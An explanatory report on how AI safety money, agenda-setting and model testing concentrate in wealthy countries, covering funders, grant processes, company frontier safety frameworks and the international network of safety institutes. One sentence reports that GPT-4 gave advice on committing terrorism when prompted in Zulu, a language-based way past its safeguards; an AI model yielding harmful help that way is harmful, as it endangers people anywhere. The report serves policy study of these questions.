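# Global inequity in which AI harms and safety priorities receive funding and attention

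## What does the complaint about unequal attention say?

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Most of its money, staff and official bodies are in a few wealthy countries. Critics, many of them from Africa, Asia and Latin America, say the work focuses on those countries' concerns and neglects harm that AI already does elsewhere. The complaint matters because philanthropists and governments have limited budgets for this work, and testers can check a model for only so many dangers before a company releases it.

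Liz Orembo works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Orembo argues that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can pass every safety evaluation and still do harm when used in another country, where the language, institutions and people around it are different. Safety evaluations are structured tests of what a system does or how well its safeguards hold. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel which reported that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an error that a test of whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon would not catch.

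### What the terms mean

In the broad sense, AI safety covers any harm from AI in use, including wrongly cancelled welfare benefits and cyberattacks. In the narrow sense, it covers only harm from the most capable models. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field tends to define itself in the broad sense but work on safety in the narrow sense. They cite definitions and mission statements that start with preventing harm in general and end up focusing on catastrophe from future systems. Some documents fall between the two senses. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, concentrates on general-purpose AI but also reviews its effects on labour markets and the concentration of power.

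The disagreement is therefore partly about what "safety" means. A critic who uses the broad sense can accuse a laboratory of neglecting safety in welfare offices, and the laboratory can reply that it uses the narrow sense and never claimed to work on welfare offices. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundary of a field affects whom researchers read and work with, and whom politicians treat as experts. They want the field to adopt the broad sense for that reason.

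Orembo instead distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. A model risk comes from what a model is able to do, such as deceiving people or helping with a cyberattack. A deployment risk arises when somebody uses a system in a particular place, as when a credit-scoring system shuts out informal workers or an automated welfare system gives claimants no way to appeal. The idea predates these terms. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) had already proposed three layers of testing, covering the model's capabilities, its interactions with users, and its effects on society. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) treats safety as a property of the whole system, including operators and work instructions, that nobody can determine from the model alone.

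The distinction is sometimes unclear. Orembo counts language failures as deployment risks, but Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, mention that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when users prompted it in Zulu. The weakness was in the model itself, and it threatened people far from South Africa because anyone anywhere can paste in a Zulu prompt.

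Orembo argues that the same system can do more damage in one country than in another because the usual safeguards depend on working courts, data protection authorities and a press that can expose failures. A company's transparency report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit only where these exist. The argument applies most strongly to fragile democracies, which hold contested elections but have weak courts, press or electoral bodies. If it is right, a forged recording of a candidate should do the most damage where no trusted body can refute it before the vote. Elections are a good place to test that prediction.

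The Global South includes Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia and the Pacific. Some authors say "Global Majority" instead, sometimes with a different meaning. In *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) use "Global South" for states and "Global Majority" for communities with a history of exploitation or racialisation, some of which live in Europe and North America. Both terms can be criticised for grouping very different places together. Orembo concedes that Africa's fifty-four countries differ enormously in institutional capacity. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) note a contrast within Southeast Asia in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, where Singapore chaired a session at the Bletchley summit while Thailand and Vietnam did not attend the summit. "Fragile democracy" is also not a synonym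 for the South, because some Southern countries have strong courts and electoral bodies and some European countries do not.

### Where the complaint came from

The complaint is older than the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. An early target was AI ethics. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) used the idea of "coloniality" from decolonial theory, meaning patterns of power between coloniser and colonised that outlast colonial rule. They found such patterns in their own industry; two of the three worked at Google-owned DeepMind. Companies sent data labelling to badly paid workers, many of them in former colonies, and richer countries wrote most of the ethics guidelines. The Asilomar principles of 2017, an early code for AI, covered autonomous weapons and very advanced AI, but not the fact that conflict zones in developing countries feel such dangers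 first.

One of their cases was the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica. They wrote that the firm tested its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection law there was weaker than in Britain, and that it meant to use them later in American and British votes. They called this "ethics dumping", the export of practices that would break the rules at home, and asked why the firm drew international attention only once its work involved Western democracies. Kenya voted in August 2017, after both the American election and the British referendum of 2016, so only Nigeria's election could have been a test for those votes, but their question about attention still applies.

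Anthony and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, applied the argument to AI governance. In Tanzania, where most roads are at best partly paved, the government wanted AI to help it budget for repairs. Existing algorithms, trained on smooth American and European roads, performed poorly, so researchers trained a new one on local data. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, Chinasa Okolo opened a series at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with a direct criticism of AI safety. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) argued that the field mainly served institutions in high-income countries and often put abstract future scenarios ahead of present harm. One proposed remedy was to test models on West African and Brazilian school exams as well as the American bar exam. Okolo added that AI also disproportionately harms marginalised groups in rich countries.

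The contributors to the series had different complaints. At its launch event, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Ben Kereopa-Yorke, speaking on Oceania, called the AI safety movement "a form of technological theology" and wanted it to address present harms, such as data centres' use of water and power. Maia Levy Daniel, on Latin America, doubted that Spanish has a perfect translation for "AI safety". Grace Chege, on Africa, defined AI safety as preventing societal harm from frontier systems, which is close to the narrow sense. Ee and Kraprayoon asked for a larger part in frontier-risk work. They argued that estimates of how much AI helps cybercriminals would improve if testers drew on what Southeast Asians know about the scam centres of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Three months later, Wiaterek and colleagues, Okolo among them, warned that advanced AI could cause devastation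 or even human extinction, and expected its risks to fall harder on Africa.

Some of these critics want the field to focus on different harms, while others want a bigger share of the work it already does. Moving money from cyber-risk testing to audits of welfare systems would partly address Kereopa-Yorke's complaint but worsen the problem Ee and Kraprayoon describe. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, an essay by a Brazilian researcher, looks for common ground in the idea that people might slowly lose control to AI as it takes over work and decisions. This gradual loss of control resembles the economic and technological dependency that Latin Americans have long described.

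### Four claims inside the complaint

The complaint bundles together four claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

1. Wealthy countries hold most of the money, staff and seats in AI safety.
2. Researchers, companies and governments do less to study and prevent AI harm in the rest of the world.
3. The concentration causes the neglect.
4. The result is unjust, or wasteful.

Concentration is the easiest to check, by counting grants by the recipient's country, staff by place of work, and seats on official bodies. These counts need a comparison because wealthy countries dominate most kinds of research. In *Whose fairness?* (2026), Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, most of them at a research centre in Nepal, examined 692 publications on AI bias, a present harm of the kind many critics want the field to take up. First authors in the United States accounted for 48.7% of the publications,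 and for 58.3% of those on general fairness, the area that supplies other specialities with definitions and tests. China had the second-largest group of authors, so any figure for a "Southern" share depends heavily on whether China is included. Concentration is clearly not unique to extreme-risk work, and a funder who moved all its money from catastrophic risk to bias would, on current patterns, still be funding many researchers in the United States.

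Neglect is harder to show because it depends on how much attention a harm gets relative to its size. Nobody can say that researchers study AI harm in Malawi too little without knowing roughly how much harm there is, and that is unknown because there is so little research. The best evidence would come from studying one system in several countries and comparing how often it fails and how often anyone notices and fixes the failures. Publication counts are weaker evidence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which is mainly about race, used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. Of the 4,226 papers on AI ethics, 42 dealt mainly with the Global South or decolonial perspectives. The true number is likely higher, because each paper got only one main topic and a study of biased lending in India would probably have been classed under fairness. Of the 2,182 safety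 papers, 0.8% drew on evidence from deployed systems. That fits Orembo's point about deployment risk, although Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, which put much of the work on present harm under ethics.

The claim that some AI harms are neglected would be weaker if local bodies were addressing them under other names. For example, a data protection authority may stop a bad identity scheme without ever calling this AI safety, so a survey of safety grants would not include it.

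Much of the argument depends on the causal claim, which has weaker support so far. It comes in two versions. In the diversion version, work on extreme risks draws money and attention away from present harm. Silva and Oduro's figures don't fit this version well. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and held their share at between 5% and 7%. Ethics might have grown faster without the competition, but it did not shrink. Public concern about present harm also seems to hold up. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people dramatic warnings about AI and found that their worry about current problems stayed high. The participants in the three experiments (over 10,000, according to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation initiative)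 were all from the United States and Britain. The experiments measured what people worry about, not where foundations send grants.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, partly because politicians have electoral reasons to keep working on present problems. But those reasons apply only to problems that matter to their own voters, so they don't lead members of Congress to address harm from AI credit scoring in Nairobi.

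The other version of the causal claim is about agenda-setting, the process by which some problems come to count as needing money and action and others do not. It does not depend on diversion. If the people who set the agenda live in a few places, they will tend to measure what they can see from there. Orembo reports that Costa Rica's science minister made this point at a UN meeting in July 2026, saying that concentrated AI infrastructure produces concentrated evidence about its risks. Good evidence for this version would be a before-and-after case, such as a testing body that admitted new members and then began to test for something it had ignored. A rival explanation is that governments in the South have priorities of their own. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that African governments stress development almost everywhere but safety only unevenly.

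Injustice and waste are separate charges. Whether present spending is wasteful depends on whether another million dollars would prevent more harm in Lagos than in London. The charge of injustice is about people who bear a risk without a say in it or a remedy for it, and counting grants can't settle that. A defender of present priorities can accept both the concentration and the neglect and still reject the charges, because preventing a catastrophe protects everyone wherever the work happens. If Wiaterek and colleagues are right about who would suffer most, Africans would gain more than others from such work. That defence depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the work makes it less likely.

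Neglect can also be unjust whatever its cause. If a government's faulty software cuts off someone's benefits, the government owes that person a remedy, whether or not anyone diverted money from checking the software to work on extreme risks. But the right solution depends on the cause. If extreme-risk work did not cause the gap in funding and attention, cutting that work will not fix it, and new money or new institutions would be needed.

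## Who pays for AI safety work, and where?

AI companies pay for a good deal of safety work on their own models but mostly do not disclose the cost. Outside the companies, much of the money comes from a few philanthropic funders who worry about catastrophe, and another large part comes from governments. Foundations and aid agencies that care about AI's everyday effects have far less to give, and some of these foundations spend most of their funding in the United States.

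### Money aimed at extreme risks

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Its staff now think AI could transform society within a few years. They also expect many new donors, and want organisations to grow in time to spend that money well.

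The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is new to funding AI safety work. Its "AI resilience" programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, model behaviour, and AI's effect on young people. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The foundation plans to put $25 billion into resilience and medical research over an unspecified number of years.

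The table also lists three smaller funders. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on protecting future generations. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that works on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, most of which aim to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. The entries for these three come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide for people seeking grants.

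| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | over $130m in preparation by June |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60m | aimed for $200m, on a page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | up to $100m, including other causes |
| SFF | $34m | $63m recommended in its main round |

Some rows in the table share a source of money. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding SFF's 2026 round and is providing $29 million of the $63 million, so almost half of the round comes from the same fortune as Coefficient's grants.

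Manifund's estimates for thirteen funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because the funders also give to one another. None of the thirteen appears to have its main office in the Global South. One of them, the Astralis Foundation, which has British and Swedish arms, makes a point of funding safety work in Asia, including China, and its other stated region is Europe. It supports the Singapore AI Safety Hub and planned to reach about $100 million in 2026.

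### Public-interest, government and development money

Foundations concerned about AI's effects on work, schools and democracy are a likely source of money for addressing present harms. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, set up a pooled fund called Humanity AI to make AI serve the public good. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* covers the fund's first $8 million: ten grants of $500,000, and $3 million for a project to host discussions in American libraries about how communities can direct AI. Every recipient is an American organisation, so none of this money goes directly to organisations in the Global South, though the Pulitzer Center will use its grant to help journalists around the world report on AI. The other $10 million is for an open call, and Humanity AI (2026) invited applications from nonprofits based in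 the United States.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation in Boston spends more, and more widely. It reported $75.8 million in charitable spending on AI "for public purpose" in 2025. That is a large amount for this kind of philanthropy, but Coefficient's biggest safety grant was $160 million. It went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. A critic who wants donors to switch from extreme risks to present harm is therefore asking them to move money into a much smaller pool of funding. Much of that pool is also in the United States, as is much of the research on AI bias.

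Governments pay through their AI safety institutes and research agencies. Britain's institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. It now runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to a notice on the grants site Granted AI, the fund's first awards went to 60 projects across eight countries. The American institute works with two research agencies on AI Forge, a programme that offers about $1.5 million a year per project but is open only to American universities.

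*A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's publications and funding, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It credits this to half a dozen funders, including bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, all of which are wealthy. The finding should be treated carefully, because the study's data include only about $1 million in grants for interpretability (the attempt to understand what happens inside a model), which looks low. Philanthropy may also be ahead again, since Coefficient's giving has grown about sixfold since 2024.

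Development funders pay to spread AI as well as to make it safe. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, the British government announced AI for Development (AI4D), an £80 million collaboration with Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the Gates Foundation and others. The programme focuses on Africa, where its aims include university research labs, AI that works in African languages, and help for governments drafting rules. The £80 million total does not separate safety spending from the rest. Even if all of it counted as safety money, it would be less than a third of what Coefficient committed in one month of 2026.

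### How a grant gets made

The way the big extreme-risk funders find people to fund distances them from African and Latin American applicants, though none of them has a rule against such applicants.

Coefficient's staff increasingly seek out new projects to fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a hiring post by one of them, describes how they identify a gap in the field, recruit someone to found an organisation to fill it, and help that person start quickly. This takes much more staff time per dollar granted than answering applications, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls to free up time for it. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year.

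Coefficient Giving can make grants very quickly. Twelve days after first discussing the idea, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. But a grant like this starts with a conversation, and a researcher in Lima or Lagos is less likely to know anyone at Coefficient than a prize-winning mathematician is. Coefficient particularly wants founders from the staff of frontier AI companies, many of whom live around San Francisco or London. Its grantmakers may also come from a narrow group. In the comments on the hiring post, one of them gave four examples of successful junior hires, and a reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

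Longview relies on people it knows more formally. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a longlist drawn up by its own researchers and its "expert network", followed by a two-stage investigation. At least two staff members must find a project exceptional before Longview recommends it to donors. Longview says that everyone counts equally, wherever and whenever they live. It applies that principle when it values a grant's benefits, but a project that nobody in the network has heard of never reaches that step. Longview Philanthropy reported that its public fund's 2025 grants supported policy work on the United States and Europe and talks between the United States and China. Those are sensible targets for a funder trying to influence the countries that build frontier models, so the choice of places reflects strategy as well as who Longview knows.

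SFF takes applications, but well-connected people decide what happens to them. According to Manifund, about 40 individuals each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and winning one guarantees a place in the next full round. Over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had first received a quick grant. Twelve part-time recommenders advised on the 2026 round. Macroscopic finds most of its grantees through its own research and does not answer most proposals.

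Open calls for proposals should help outsiders, and some do. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, welcomed individuals and organisations worldwide. A detailed call for technical research also helped more than triple Coefficient's giving in that area, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, offers up to $20,000 through an application that takes 15 minutes. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 of these rapid grants, averaging about $3,000. They are probably the easiest way for someone without connections to get funding, though they are too small to pay for an institute.

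Other calls exclude foreign groups in their eligibility rules. The OpenAI Foundation runs a People-First AI Fund for community groups, which *Committing to communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) restricts to American charities that work mainly in the United States. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming* (Vota, 2026) points out that a health charity in Kisumu, Kenya, could absorb such a grant as easily as one of the same size in Cleveland. The law does not require this restriction, since American foundations have a long-established procedure for determining that a foreign group is equivalent to an American charity.

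The OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership and a global open call for cities that want to use frontier AI in public services. Cities in the Global South can apply for help adopting the technology, but groups there that want to study its harms have no equivalent route, because the OpenAI Foundation has no public application route for AI safety work in any country.

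Funders can also exclude applicants because of their subject matter, wherever they live. Coefficient's call for founders automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This rule would exclude a Californian team auditing welfare software but allow a Kenyan team working on dangerous cyber capabilities to apply.

Nobody has measured how much proximity itself matters in AI safety funding. The closest evidence is about foundations in general. The Center for Global Development's *What Does Philanthropy's Global Footprint Tell Us About Its Role* examined about $32 billion that 41 large foundations gave across borders between 2017 and 2023. The chance that a given foundation would enter a country in a given year was about 1.6% if no foundations were already active there, and over 12% if 20 or more were. Foundations may be following each other, but the link weakened when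 the analysis compared each country with its own past. This suggests that the same features attract many funders at once, probably including good partners and easy working conditions. The study also found that foundations tend to stay where they have already worked, which makes a first grant valuable, and that their presence in Africa and in fragile states had grown.

Funders have a reasonable defence for favouring groups they already know. Coefficient is short of staff time more than money, and checking an unfamiliar group on another continent takes longer than renewing a grant to a familiar one. If AI may change the world within a few years, that delay is a drawback. But the same argument applies every year, and a funder that always accepts it will never get to know unfamiliar groups.

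### One grant list, sorted by country

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation publishes every grant, so readers can check where the money goes. Its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* lists 149 grants for 2025, totaling $63.4 million. The announced total of $75.8 million covers all "charitable spend", and the difference may include spending on the in-house technical teams that advise grantees.

The list has no addresses, so sorting it means going by where each organisation has its main office. Eleven grants clearly went to organisations in the Global South:

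| Country | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2 | $650,000 |
| Kenya | 2 | $600,000 |
| Colombia | 2 | $400,000 |
| Argentina | 1 | $250,000 |
| Chile | 1 | $250,000 |
| Nigeria | 1 | $150,000 |
| South Africa | 1 | $150,000 |
| India | 1 | $52,500 |
| Total | 11 | $2,502,500 |

That is 3.9% of the grant money.

The figure depends on which organisations count as Southern. Jacaranda Health runs maternal health services from Kenya, and Karya organises data work from India, but both also have legal entities in the United States. Twelve grants, worth $4.9 million, went to organisations like these, which work mainly in the South and are in most cases also registered in the United States. Counting these grants raises the share to 11.7%.

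A recipient's address is also a poor guide to who benefits. The foundation gave $900,000 to Open Climate Fix, a British group, to forecast renewable energy for India's electricity grids. It gave $700,000 to Jhpiego, an American health organisation, for a tool that scores HIV patients' risk in Nigeria. Eleven such grants, worth $5.1 million, went to organisations outside the South for work that the foundation describes as for Southern countries or regions. Including them raises the share to 19.7%, which still excludes worldwide projects such as a World Bank system for predicting food crises.

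The figure near 20% is more relevant to whose lives the money might improve, and the 3.9% to who controls the money and chooses the problems. Other funders show this gap too. Vota cites research by two American philanthropy bodies which found that only about 13% of grant money for international causes reached groups working in the country where they were registered. McGovern did a little better on a roughly similar measure, with a fifth of the $12.5 million for Southern organisations or Southern work going to the eleven clear cases.

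Very little of this money funds safety work, even in the broad sense. Four of those eleven grants went to groups working on how institutions govern AI: Derechos Digitales in Chile, Fundación Karisma in Colombia, LAPIN in Brazil and Lawyers Hub in Kenya. Together they received $1 million, or 1.6% of the grant money. Karisma's $200,000, for a Latin American coalition on digital welfare, comes closest to addressing the deployment risks that Orembo describes. Most of the other seven grants fund AI literacy or the building of AI tools. McGovern's American grants follow a similar pattern, with a great deal of money going to newsrooms, clinics and charities that want to use AI, so this emphasis is not specific to its grants in the South.

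### The missing count, and what African groups receive

There appears to be no published breakdown of AI safety grants by country. The best database is Trace, run by Manifund, which had recorded more than 4,900 grants totaling $3.5 billion by November 2026. It sorts them by funder, recipient and cause. AI assigned most of the cause labels, and some totals are guesses because the funders do not report their donations.

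Somebody could look up the recipients' addresses and make a table for Trace like the one above for McGovern, but it would have large gaps. Coefficient's own public database omits its $160 million grant to Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published its list of resilience grants by November. Trace lists individual grants for only 9% of the estimated $47 million that one fund gave. Wealthy countries very probably receive most of the funding, given who the largest known recipients are, but nobody can yet give a reliable percentage.

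African groups have published little about their finances. An organiser of AI safety courses in Nigeria has complained that there is almost no funding for this work, and that most of the few people doing it in Africa fit it around other jobs. The traceable grants are small by the field's standards. Lawyers Hub received $300,000 from McGovern for its Africa AI Policy Lab, while Coefficient renewed its funding for Epoch AI, an American group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. The Foresight Institute, a Californian funder, has added a community node in Cape Town, but its AI grants strongly favour applicants who will work in person in San Francisco or Berlin.

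Some African work depends on development money and is not called AI safety. IDRC, for example, has supported the African Observatory on Responsible AI at the Global Center on AI Governance. The Center has published a study based on thousands of hours of interviews with South Africans about their attitudes to AI.

Vota reports that in July 2026 Coefficient raised its allocation for the year to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to $1 billion, most of it for malaria prevention, vitamin A and vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa. Coefficient expects to spend about as much on AI safety. An African group that investigates wrongful exclusion from welfare may not fit either budget, because it cannot show that it saves lives as cheaply as bed nets do, and it does not work on catastrophic risk.

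## Who decides which harms count as safety problems?

Funders choose which projects to support, but they mostly choose from a list of dangers that other people drew up. AI companies wrote the most influential version of that list. Government institutes, an international scientific report and a series of summits have since widened or narrowed it.

### The companies' lists

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy that tied its precautions to what its models could do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the British research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. It also describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

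In a framework of this kind, the company usually names a few severe harms, describes the abilities a model would need to cause each one, and promises extra safeguards once tests suggest that a model has those abilities. The framework requires no action on harms the company has not named, though the company may have other rules for them.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with such policies. Eight have their head offices in the United States, and a ninth, Google DeepMind, is based in Britain but American-owned. The other three are Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, so none of the twelve is based in Africa or Latin America.

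Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out these leading companies' categories of harm. The categories overlap a good deal and differ most on political manipulation.

| Company | Dangers that trigger safeguards | Political manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Outside the policy |
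| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Exploratory threshold |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Outside the framework, under usage rules and monitoring |

Manipulation is the risk category that matters most for elections. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion when it decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". It said it would instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported praise for the clearer categories and criticism of the decision to remove persuasion. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*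 surveyed national strategies and found that when African governments discuss AI safety at all, disinformation is among the dangers they raise most.

Then in May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). It lists election interference by name, under "harmful manipulation". European law is the most likely reason, because the code of practice under the EU's AI Act names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Outsiders can therefore change a company's list, but this outsider was a regulator for one of the world's largest markets, and few governments in the Global South have that leverage.

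The category has come back in a weaker form. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks in the document and divides each into tiers. It has no tiers yet for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable because a persuasive paragraph does little damage until someone spreads it through thousands of accounts. But the protection then depends on whether the company's staff and software detect campaigns in Malawi as readily as in Michigan.

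Google argues against security measures for manipulation that would hinder innovation, partly because the harm would build slowly and partly because of "the viability of social defenses". Orembo's argument calls the second reason into question, because those defences are weakest in fragile democracies. Google's reasoning has little practical effect for now, because it recommends the same minimum level of security for manipulation as for biological weapons.

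OpenAI's five criteria would exclude most deployment risks in any country. Wrongful exclusion from welfare, for example, is plausible and, for the claimant, severe. But it is not new, because officials made such mistakes long before AI, and it is not irremediable, because a government can usually restore the payments. The newer framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If ten thousand separate errors over a year deprived ten thousand families of food aid, the harm would not obviously meet that definition. A dollar threshold also gives less weight to the same destruction where property is cheaper.

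Some companies list more harms. Silva and Oduro point to NVIDIA, whose framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and to Cohere, which includes harm from ordinary use. These exceptions show that companies can include everyday harms in their frameworks if they want to.

A company could also commit to searching for dangers it has not thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on this and gave most of them scores near zero. This gap matters more for people who live far from the companies' offices, because staff are less likely to think of their problems.

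*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that these lists influence people well beyond the companies. If risk is a property of a model, then responsibility falls to its developers and the technical experts who test it, and questions of rights and remedies get pushed aside. GovAI's account of how the frameworks fed into legislation gives this argument some support. The European code complicates it, because there legislators and regulators pushed a category back onto a company's list.

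### The institutes that test models

Governments set up AI safety institutes partly so that someone other than AI companies would test the models, but the institutes still need the companies' cooperation. The British and American institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which a company could decline to renew. The EU's AI Office is an exception because the AI Act lets it demand access to a model for evaluation. An institute in a country with a small market and no frontier AI company has much less bargaining power.

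The institutes cooperate through a network founded in 2024. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the current members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

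That makes ten members, though *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a critique of AI oversight in the Global South, counts eleven, with Kenya and Singapore as the only two from the South. The count of two is right if "Global South" is a geographic term. But Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, so Kenya is the only member that resembles the places the critics have in mind. No Latin American country is a member, and neither is India or China.

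Members of the network can differ in how much influence they have. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each of the ten institutes did in the network's three published joint tests. They distinguished authority over a test's design (what it covers and how the testers score it) from authority over the resources it runs on, such as computing power, funding and access to the models. The institutes that led each test had both kinds of authority, and they ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

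Kenya's role grew from one test to the next. In the February 2025 exercise, its staff labelled and analysed Kiswahili answers. For a test of AI agents that July, they wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other institute that wasn't leading the test contributed new tasks.

This is the closest so far to the before-and-after evidence that would support the agenda-setting claim, because a Southern member took a larger part and the test came to include dangers it had chosen. The example is modest, though, because other institutes had set the categories of harm, and the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools. It is also unclear from the records whether the leaders would have covered the same kinds of fraud without Kenya.

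National wealth does not fully explain the division of labour. Like Kenya, Canada has no documented model runs in any of the three tests, while Australia ran its own in two. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada had wanted to run models. An institute with little computing power might prefer to contribute language expertise and leave the rest to Singapore.

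Members also have national interests to look after. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is unsurprising, since the US government funds the institute. Other members presumably do the same for their own countries, but countries outside the network have no one there to represent them.

### Do the institutes cover elections?

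Published accounts disagree about whether election interference is treated as a safety problem. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* includes it among the institutes' subjects, along with biological and cyber risks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro describe the prevailing idea of safety as covering weapons, cyber-offence and loss of control, which leaves elections out.

The institutes' priorities differ. The British institute studies how AI influences people, including through political persuasion. The American one has emphasised cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons since its reorganisation in 2025. The EU's AI Office supervises companies under the code that covers harmful manipulation. None of the network's three joint tests was about elections.

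Not every institute covers election interference, but some do relevant work. That work mostly concerns what a model can do, such as change a person's opinion in conversation, rather than how to find out who made a fake recording of a candidate or get a correction to voters before polling day. Researchers running a persuasion experiment might find that a model is dangerous without helping an electoral commission that has three days to respond to a forgery.

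### The scientific report and the research behind it

The *International AI Safety Report* draws on a wider range of countries than the network. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition include Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa, and Brazil, Chile and Mexico from Latin America, but not the United States.

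The panel gives technical feedback only and advises the chair on content. A Nigerian nominee can point out that a draft ignores some harm, but the panel cannot require a chapter on it. The report's scope is at least wider than the company frameworks' scope.

*Open Veins* criticises the report's first edition, in 2025, for setting no research directives for evaluating AI in the Global South. The criticism is partly misplaced, because it treats the report as the network's work, when the Bletchley summit gave the report a separate mandate. The report also endorses no particular policy and mainly summarises existing research. Its more serious limitation is that it can provide little information about harms that nobody has studied.

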